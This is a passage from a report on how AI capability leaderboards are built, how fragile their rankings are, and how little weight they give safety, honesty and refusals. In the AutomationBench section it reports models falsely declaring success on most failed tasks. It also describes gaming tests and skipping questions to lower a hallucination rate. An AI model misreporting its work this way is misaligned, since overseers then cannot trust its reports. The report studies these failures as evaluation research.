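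The distinction affects how well the index predicts a model's performance on untested tasks. In a deep world, a high score is good evidence that a model will do well on any task, whereas in a contingent world it is good evidence only for the kinds of task that developers have chosen to work on.

Epoch now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but lost by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A software company relying on the general index would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering, though only by three points.

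A single scale works much less well once it includes people. Most people get nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI's puzzles and do little better than chance on GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so one difficulty rating per test can't fit both people and these models.

Researchers outside Epoch addressed this in August 2026 with a version of the model that gives every test-taker four abilities, which each benchmark draws on to different degrees. They included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. The four abilities that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models were ahead of every human group on science but behind the experts on puzzles.

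This version predicted held-out scores better than a single scale did, but different runs initially produced different sets of abilities. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained scores. To make the results more consistent, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently.

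### Thin links and selected results

In the example with models A, B and C, A and C could be compared only through B. If B's developer had trained it on the easy test, raising its score there from 73% to 88%, the estimated gap between A and C would have grown from 20 points to 30, even though neither A nor C had changed. Real estimates usually use many models like B to link tests, but the newest tests have the fewest.

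When almost every model scores near zero on a new, hard benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model takes five tests with equal influence, and its scores on four suggest a capability of 160 while the fifth suggests 150. With all five, the estimate is about 158. If the developer withholds the fifth result, the estimate rises to 160, and that two-point difference is as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 was. Epoch limits this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which report unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

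Taking the best result across settings creates a smaller bias. If three settings are equally good and chance moves each score by about three percentage points, the best of the three will be about 2.5 points too high on average. On a test with a slope of 0.1 and a score near 50%, that error raises the capability estimate by one point. A model with results at only one setting does not get this increase.

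The formula cannot distinguish real ability from score gains due to training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weights models do more of this training. If so, the index may understate how far behind those models are.

### Anthropic's internal version

In April 2026, Anthropic began using its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to check whether AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic described the AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on how it tested the model. The AECI combined Epoch's public data with Anthropic's results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

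Few models and tests connect the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores directly with Epoch's. Outsiders also cannot recalculate Anthropic's scores without its internal results. Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic found that its best models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which of three models marked the start of the recent period. It nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the speed of progress, mainly because staff it interviewed attributed the gains to human research. Anthropic could not publish the details, so readers cannot check the most important evidence.

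By September, however, results from newer models suggested that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old rate, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The card also gives scores for three recent models.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
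| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The three scores are within 2.5 points of each other, while each interval is at least nine points wide. Anthropic calculated the intervals by refitting the statistical model 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they mostly show how much the scores depend on the choice of benchmarks. The shortage of hard benchmarks adds to the uncertainty. When Anthropic introduced the index, most of its benchmarks were already too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

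*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, compares the scores with METR's time horizons. It notes that Anthropic's first chart gave the anchor value of 130 to the wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because two versions had the same name. The estimates in Ho and colleagues' paper put those versions about four points apart on Epoch's scale. Anthropic corrected the error in its next system card.

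The post also found that the AECI explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and used this relationship to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR could not readily check the prediction because the longest task in its test suite at the time took people 30 hours.

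## How far rankings change when the choices change

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a ranking depends on its maker's choices. An analyst changes one choice, recalculates the ranking and compares it with the published one. The usual changes are:

- leaving out one component at a time
- drawing new weights at random, often thousands of times
- normalising the scores in another way, or replacing the mean with the median
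- drawing a new sample of questions from each test.

Changing the components, weights or normalisation shows whether another index maker could have reached a different ranking from the same results. Drawing new questions shows how much the ranking depends on which questions happened to be chosen. Kendall's tau between two rankings can be high even when the top model changes, so a useful analysis reports both tau and any change in the leader.

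Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A leads model B by d₁ points on one component and d₂ points on another, where a negative number means A is behind. Moving a share δ of the total weight from the first component to the second reduces A's overall lead by δ × (d₁ − d₂). If A leads by one point overall, is eight points ahead on the first component and is two behind on the second, the models tie when δ = 1 / (8 + 2), or ten percentage points of the total weight. If A is ahead on every component, B cannot overtake it under any weights.

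### Six tests with fewer than two dimensions

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave equal weight to six tests: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. The leaderboard, now retired, ranked only open-weights models, so the paper's figures may not hold for today's leading closed models.

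To estimate how many separate things the six tests measure, Sha and Zhao use principal component analysis, the same method that identified "Claudiness". If p₁ to p₆ are the shares of the variation between models that the six components capture, then

effective dimensionality = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²).

On this leaderboard, the largest component captures 75.6% of the variation in the six scores, and the effective dimensionality is 1.7. Effective dimensionality would be 6 if six components captured equal shares of the variation, and 1 if a single component captured all of it. The six scores therefore carry about as much independent information as two unrelated tests would, or slightly less.

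Much of the overlap is between BBH and MMLU-Pro, whose rank correlation is 0.96. For two tests on the same scale with correlation ρ, the effective dimensionality is 2 / (1 + ρ²), which is 2 for uncorrelated tests and 1.04 for a correlation of 0.96. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality of the whole set by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval, which has the weakest correlations with the other tests, changes it by 0.30.

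Sha and Zhao recommend this measure as a quick screen for redundancy. Its value of 1.7 is not a count of abilities, because different skills can improve together. The value also depends on which models are in the data, ranging from 1.49 to 2.20 across the seven groups they checked.

### New weights or new tests

Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights. With every possible set equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. They also drew weights that stayed closer to equal and weights that varied more. The first column of the table gives the standard deviation of each test's weight around the equal share of 16.7%.

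| Typical distance from an equal weight | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 14 (every set of weights equally likely) | 38% |
| 29 | 63% |

The draws behind the 38% figure include weightings that few people would defend; in about 19% of those draws, a single test gets more than half the total weight. The 12% figure is better evidence of fragility, because reasonable people could easily choose weights five points away from an equal share. Even so, the published leader kept first place in 88% of those draws.

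Leaving out tests changed the ranking too.

| Tests kept | Tau with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 |
| IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro (the best set of four) | 0.943 |
| IFEval, MATH and MuSR | 0.837 |
| The worst set of four | 0.764 |

A tau of 0.946 means that about 97% of pairs of models stay in the same order. But without MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Although MMLU-Pro adds almost no independent information, removing it also changes the weights. BBH and MMLU-Pro together had a third of the total weight, while BBH alone has a fifth, so the ability they share loses much of its influence.

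Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their results make this plausible but don't compare the two on equal terms, because they report taus for the sets of tests and changes of leader for the random weights. The two choices also overlap, since leaving out a test is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

The results also depend on how similar the models are. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5, largely because bigger models do better on both. Among a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average of them with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both. This limit is 0.87 when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.42 when ρ is −0.64. A composite of these two tests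 can therefore match both fairly well when the models vary widely in size, but not within that subset.

Sha and Zhao also sorted the models on the full leaderboard by overall score and analyzed them 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality was 1.40 for fairly strong models and 2.52 for the strongest. The best models had more varied strengths, so weights probably matter more for the top places than for those just below.

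### Rankings that hardly move

Other composites are much more stable. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial tasks that required calling software tools. The overall score is the mean of nine measures, such as whether the model chose the right tools, avoided repeated calls and gave a correct answer. The ranking had a tau of at least 0.974 with the published one when the score left out any one measure, used the median instead of the mean, or averaged within groups of measures first.

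With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 means only one pair changed places. For example, Kimi 2.5 led Qwen3.5-397B by 0.643 to 0.639, but falls behind it when the score leaves out the measure of how few steps a model takes. The top three models were the same in every version.

Six of the nine measures use marks from 1 to 5, which Cao and colleagues normalise by dividing by 5, so the lowest mark becomes 0.2. Rescaling the marks so that the lowest becomes 0 gives those measures 25% more influence, but this too leaves all 13 models in the same order.

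Changing the judge had a larger effect than removing any measure. The original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had itself ranked second. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, two pairs of models swapped places and tau fell to 0.949. One swap put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.734 to 0.731.

In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), models run a simulated online clothes shop. The composite gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (working until the end). Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated the ranking of seven models with more weight on reliability, and again with business results alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places every time.

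The component scores explain why.

| Model | Business | Reliability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 1.000 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 1.000 |

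Continuity adds the same amount to every model's score, and the other two components rank the models almost identically. Changing the weights, as long as they all stay positive, can therefore reverse only one pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. With continuity fixed at 10% of the total weight, GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead when reliability has more than about 31%.

The ranking also depends on which tasks are included. The suite has 11 tasks, each a different situation for the shop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stays first if any one of them is left out, but Claude Opus 4.8 moves just ahead, by 0.681 to 0.680, without both the routine-operations task and the one that involves rebuilding the shop. A separate task that lasts a full simulated year changes the order much more. Muse Spark 1.2 rises from last to fifth, and Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from fifth to last. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also used different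 agent software for that task, which may account for some of the change.

A ranking is stable when the gaps between models are large and the components rank the models similarly. FinTrace has only 13 models, with scores from 0.412 to 0.788, so most adjacent scores are far apart. The Open LLM Leaderboard had thousands of models, many of them with close scores, so small changes could move a model by hundreds of places. These results don't show which leaderboard has the better tests, because duplicated tests also make a ranking stable.

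### Luck in the choice of questions

All of these checks use the published scores, but each score comes from a limited sample of tasks. If a model would solve 79% of all similar tasks, its score on a test of 500 has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500). When two models take the same test, an easy set of tasks raises both scores, so the standard error of the gap between them depends on how often only one of them solves a task. If that happens on 10% of the tasks and the models are equally good, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points.

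Ranking also introduces a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. The model with the highest score is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its ability.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how the choice of tasks affects rankings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. At the time, the leaderboard had 173 models, and two shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers used a bootstrap. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on those tasks. They did this 5,000 times.

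The two leading models came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the 268-task draws, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the top tier because their plausible ranges of ranks overlap. These figures probably make the ranking look somewhat less certain than it is, because scores from 268 tasks are noisier than scores from 500. Smaller draws are still useful because the standard bootstrap can fail when models are nearly tied.

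Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 percentage points. In 2025 the record on this test rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. They checked their method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

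Adding tasks would reduce the bias slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the 0.9-point bias would take about 2,000 tasks. Keeping the questions private wouldn't reduce it, because it comes from chance, not cheating.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how often the top-ranked model is really the best. It uses data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard and draws new samples of prompts. Depending on the task, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time. Such low figures are possible when many models are close together. If 20 models were almost equally good, the best would come first only slightly more than 5% of the time.

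Error bars on each model's score don't solve this problem, because each describes only one model, while a claim about the winner involves all of them. *The Leaderboard Lottery* proposes replacing the single winner with a set of plausible winners. The method, multiple comparisons with the best, keeps a model in the set unless it trails the best of the others by more than chance can reasonably explain. The set includes the true best model at least 95% of the time. Across six tasks, the sets contained 8 to 35 models.

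### Reweighting the leading models

The same algebra applies to the current leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. When version 5.0 came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. GPT-6 Astra did better on both science tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt. These make up 60% and 40% of the science category, so the category scores are

- GPT-6 Astra: 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 72 = 66.6
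- Claude Opus 5.5: 0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8.

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.8 points behind in science, which counts for a quarter of the index, so it must be about 3.6 points ahead on average in the other three categories to lead by one point overall. The table shows what happens when the weight of science changes and the other three categories share the rest equally.

| Weight of science | Leader | Lead |
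|---|---|---|
| 0% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 25% (the actual weight) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 35% | About level | 0.0 |
| 50% | GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 |

The order changes when science has about 35% of the weight. Because the published totals are rounded to whole numbers, the true lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points, so the order could change at a weight anywhere from 25% to 42%.

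Artificial Analysis has itself made changes larger than ten percentage points. The general category's weight was 18% in June 2026, rose to 30% in version 4.3, released in September, and returned to 25% in October. Someone who cares mainly about scientific work could reasonably put GPT-6 Astra first.

Larger gaps are harder to reverse. Under version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between the two models. At a 5% weight, that drop accounts for about two points of the six-point gap. A 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, weighted at 10%, accounts for nearly two more. If both components were removed and the other weights scaled up to total 100%, GPT-6 Astra would still lead by about 2.4 points.

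Version 4.3 also shows how new tests can affect rankings when the category weights stay the same. On 4 September, under version 4.2, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Three days later, new tests replaced old ones in 15% of the index, and the two models tied on 53. GPT-6 Astra led on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.1% to 52.0%. If the tie was exact, doubling that test's weight to 20% and scaling down the others would put GPT-6 Astra about 0.8 points ahead.

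Luck could also account for a one-point lead in October. The index uses 70 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 from CritPt, so for a model with Claude Opus 5.5's scores, the standard errors are up to 5.9 and 7.7 percentage points. After weighting, these two tests alone give the index score a standard error of up to 1.2 points. Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench-Science task three times and each CritPt task five times, which reduces the luck in individual attempts but not the luck in which tasks are on the test. Some of the error cancels when two models take the same tasks, but calculating how much requires their results on each task.

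### What index makers publish

Epoch AI gives a lower and upper bound for each model's score on its Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has recalculated its internal version with random subsets of the benchmarks. Two papers that introduced benchmarks also included sensitivity analyses. Raghuvanshi and colleagues varied only the weights, while Cao and colleagues varied both the weights and the judge.

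Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, the size of each test and many component scores, so outsiders can do calculations like those above. It also publishes indexes for particular professions, which serve as alternative weightings, and it sometimes reports how much a revision moved the scores. But when it announced versions 4.2 and 4.3, it gave the new weights and results without showing how other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

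Index makers need only the score matrix to check for redundancy. Sha and Zhao suggest flagging any pair of tests with a correlation above 0.9 and adding a new test only if its correlation with every existing test is below 0.7.

Outsiders can't repeat the resampling so easily, because they need each model's result on every question. For the private tests, which make up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index, Artificial Analysis would have to run the resampling itself or release the results. It could release a table of passes and failures without revealing the questions.

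## Whether safety, honesty and refusals count

Changing an index's weights changes only how much its existing components count. If none of them tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, refusals can affect the ranking only by lowering the model's scores on other tests, whatever the weights.

Safety here covers three properties. A harmless model doesn't help people do damage, so it must sometimes refuse requests. An honest model doesn't assert what it has reason to think is false. A calibrated model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. The table shows where these properties count toward the main headline scores.

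| Index | Harmlessness and refusal | Honesty and calibration | Weight in the headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | No refusal test, but a penalty for unwanted side effects in AutomationBench-AA | Hallucination rate | 5% for each of the two components |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No refusal test | No dedicated test, though SimpleQA Verified covers factual recall | No fixed weights |
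| HELM (2022) | Bias and toxicity | Calibration | Separate results for each metric |
| HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities | None | None | 0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | None | TruthfulQA | A quarter at launch, later a sixth |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | None | None | 0 |
| AI Dashboard, text and vision rankings | None (a separate Risk Index covers safety) | None | 0 |
| Vals Index | None | None | 0 |
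| Arena text ranking | No separate measure | No separate measure | Depends on the voters |

Two of the benchmarks on Epoch AI's current list, Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking skills, and a higher score on either raises a model's index score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cybersecurity index with 34 more such tests. That index also rises with hacking skill, so it can show how dangerous a model might be but not whether the model would help an attacker.

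Adding a refusal test to Epoch AI's general index might barely change the ranking. The index's statistical model requires every benchmark to have a positive slope, meaning that more capable AI models should score higher. If refusals had little to do with capability, the refusal test's estimated slope would be close to zero, giving the test almost no weight.

### The hallucination component

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and gives the model no tools for looking up the answers. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

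i / (p + i + a),

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions not attempted. Correct answers are left out, so the rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right. The index uses 1 minus this rate, with a weight of 5%.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, 20 partially and 300 incorrectly, and skips 80. Its hallucination rate is 300 / 400, or 75%. If it instead skips 160 of the questions it got wrong, the rate falls to 140 / 400, or 35%. Its accuracy stays the same, but the 40-point drop adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 points to its index score, which would have been enough to change the leader in October.

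A model can therefore lead the index while guessing more than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September with a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model also got more questions right, 67.2% against 65.4%, so its wrong answers rose less, from about 22% to 24% of all questions. Claude Opus 5 had earlier taken first place even though its hallucination rate had risen to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

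The formula can also lower a model's score for answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 skipped 6.6% of the questions. If it had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy would have risen to 73.8%, but its wrong answers would have made up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, raising its hallucination rate to 91%. Under the current weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations, it would have lost about a quarter of an index point. This happens when a model's hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions it doesn't get right.

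A model that skipped every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and get all five points for that component. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which under today's weights would give it 4.85 points for accuracy and hallucination rate combined. However, even the model that skipped the most questions in Jackson and colleagues' tests attempted 42% of them.

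Jackson and colleagues also report a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It doesn't penalise a model for learning an answer it used to skip, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that skipped every question would have scored zero and still ranked fourth of 36.

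The hallucination rate is at best a partial measure of honesty because it doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from lies. It also measures how a model behaves after a warning against guessing, which ordinary users may not give.

Calibration in the strict sense has no weight in the index. In HLE-Diamond, models are asked to state their confidence in each answer, but Artificial Analysis counts only whether the answer is correct. It rewards calibration in its Decision Index, which ranks a different group of models. In the second version of that index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scores each answer from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below, and the model's confidence determines how far above or below.

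### The gate in AutomationBench-AA

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests models on office work across simulated versions of business apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one example, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The model has to find the company's policy on which takes priority, relabel the lower-priority one and post a summary on Slack. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places.

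Some of the checks are for things that should not have happened. Artificial Analysis calls these checks guardrails, and each one is a condition that holds at the start of a task and must still hold at the end. Shepard and Salimans included them to stop models from gaming the test, for example by emailing everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right person.

In the original benchmark, a model gets credit only for completing a task in full. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit but scores the task zero if the model breaks any guardrail. A model that meets three of four objectives and breaks no guardrails scores 75%, while one that meets all four but breaks a guardrail scores zero.

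The gate is strict within a task, but it has little effect on the index because AutomationBench-AA has a weight of only 5%. A model that met every objective but broke a guardrail on a tenth of the tasks would lose half an index point. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% when Artificial Analysis added the test, and the 31.5 points it missed lowered its index score by about 1.6 points. Broken guardrails account for at most that much, and probably much less, because missed objectives also lowered its score.

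The test can also miss dishonesty. In April, Shepard and Salimans found that models often declared success on tasks they had failed. This happened in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The program checks only the final state of the software, so a model that falsely reports success loses only the points for the failed task, though a human manager might consider the false report worse than the failure.

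FrontierCode penalizes one kind of cheating by giving an attempt a score of zero if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, one material hallucination sets a task's score to zero, but that benchmark is not part of the index.

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and AutomationBench-AA sets ordinary business tasks, so neither tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. On AA-Omniscience, a refusal counts as a question not attempted, which earns nothing for accuracy but is better for the hallucination rate than a wrong answer. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that refuses a task completes no objectives and scores zero.

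### How HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard dropped these measures

Before HELM in 2022, benchmarks usually measured accuracy on their main tasks and tested for problems such as toxicity separately. HELM measured seven metrics on the same tasks where possible, so that the six besides accuracy would not become "second-class citizens" to it. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022) lists the seven as accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Robustness meant coping with changes such as typos, and fairness included coping with different dialects.

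HELM Lite, launched a year later, covered only capabilities. Liang and colleagues gave practical reasons for the change. Many companies no longer let outsiders see the probabilities that their models assign to answers, which HELM needed to measure calibration. Robustness and fairness scores had closely followed accuracy, so measuring them separately seemed to add little. The team planned to develop a separate safety benchmark with the industry group MLCommons.

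Exceptions weaken the argument from correlation. In the 2022 results, some models' robustness or fairness fell sharply on particular tasks, and Stanford HAI had presented the chance to spot such cases as an advantage of measuring everything together. Someone who relies on a strong average correlation could still choose one of these models.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced the separate safety leaderboard, with five benchmarks:

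- BBQ, for social discrimination
- SimpleSafetyTests, for requests that are obviously harmful
- HarmBench, for a wider range of harmful requests
- XSTest, for harmless requests that sound dangerous, alongside genuinely unsafe ones
- AnthropicRedTeam, for attempts to draw out harmful behaviour.

HELM Capabilities followed, testing knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, but not safety. Stanford now ranked models separately on safety and capability, an approach similar to that of the older benchmarks HELM was meant to improve on.

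The Open LLM Leaderboard went through a similar change. Its first version included TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The leaderboard measured how much probability a model gave to true answers rather than false ones. TruthfulQA was one of four equally weighted tests at launch and later one of six. Even at a sixth of the score, it had more than three times the weight that Artificial Analysis now gives to avoiding hallucinations.

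Hugging Face left TruthfulQA out of the second version of its leaderboard. By then some developers were training models on data that included its questions, so a high score no longer showed much about truthfulness. That was a good reason to drop the test, but none of the six tests in the new version measured truthfulness.

### When safeguards change a capability score

Safeguards can also lower a model's score on tests that don't measure safety. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models to detect subjects such as offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers also block some harmless requests, and they can wrongly flag a benchmark question about biology or computer security.

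When a request is flagged and blocked, a less capable model can answer it instead in most cases. Anthropic calls this a fallback. A block differs from a refusal by the model itself, although Anthropic's developer interface reports both as refusals. An evaluator can count a blocked question as a failure or accept the fallback model's answer.

In June, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" at 60 on version 4.1 of its index. The score included answers from both Fable 5 and the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, the previous leader. In the launch tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks across the index, 9% of questions on each of Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience, and only 2% of the office tasks in GDPval-AA.

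Artificial Analysis says that questions blocked by every available provider may lower closed models' scores, but that the effect is "not material". Without a fallback, the effect could have been large for Claude Fable 5, which scored 64.9 at launch, 3.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. If the tasks rerouted to Claude Opus 4.8 had 8% of the index's weight, and it did as well on them as on the rest, counting them as failures would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score by about five points and taken it out of first place. This estimate is rough because the rerouted tasks may have had a different weight or been unusually hard.

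Vals AI published scores under both rules. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports frequent refusals on questions about biology and cybersecurity, again with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), on the newer model, reports results with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

| Test | Model | Fallback answers accepted | Blocked questions counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
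| Vals Index | Claude Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. Its result on the Vals Index barely changed because finance, law, tax and most coding questions rarely trigger the classifiers that block questions. The effect of blocked questions can therefore range from negligible to decisive, depending on what an index tests.

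A benchmark score can change without any change to the model itself. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. The testing company Mercor found that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about ten points lower than in June. It still ranked first, and its results on professional-services tasks were almost unchanged.

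Evaluators can adjust for a safeguard only if they know when it has been applied. Anthropic originally planned to make Claude Fable 5 less effective at some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the company apologised after an outcry and switched to a fallback that users can see. Under the original plan, an evaluator could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do.

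Safeguards can also leave gaps in the score matrix. Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because the data retention would have exposed its private questions.

How to count blocked questions depends on what the score is for. A biology laboratory choosing a model should count them as failures unless it would accept the fallback. Someone assessing what the model could do if its safeguards failed needs results with the classifiers turned off, which outsiders usually can't get.

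### Why index makers leave safety out

Index makers mainly explain the omission by citing the purpose of their indices. Artificial Analysis says its index measures capabilities. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A score that mixed capability with safety would also be harder to interpret. If it rose by three points, readers couldn't tell whether the model had become better at mathematics or at refusing to help with fraud.

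Saturation is another obstacle. Stanford AIMS Lab marks HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, based on HELM Safety results for 81 models. Part of the problem is that HELM uses an easier version of HarmBench. It gives models the requests directly, whereas the original test disguises them with 16 attack methods. Artificial Analysis also removed WildGuardTest, a test of recognising harmful content, from its Decision Index because of saturation.

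Newer refusal tests still show large differences between models, so saturation is no longer a good reason to leave out every refusal test. On 3 December, Arena released a ranking of 15 open-weights models by how often they carry out harmful requests when they have tools. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

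Refusals are also awkward to score, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on a test of only harmful requests. A fair test needs harmless requests too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index, launched on 1 December, that includes both kinds of request. It combines five tests and is separate from the Intelligence Index.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) raised the main objection to separate rankings in 2022, which is that people will treat everything outside the main score as secondary. Leaving safety out of that score can also put cautious models at a disadvantage, because questions blocked by safeguards can lower a capability score and hacking skill can raise it, while refusing to help an attacker earns no points.

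Including a refusal test wouldn't necessarily give safety much influence. If Artificial Analysis added Arena's test with a weight of 5%, the 40.6-point gap between Inkling 2 Small and MiniMax M3.1 Flash would be worth only two index points. The less safe model could make up the difference by scoring 14 percentage points higher on FrontierCode, which currently has a weight of 15%.

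## How rankings enter marketing and purchasing

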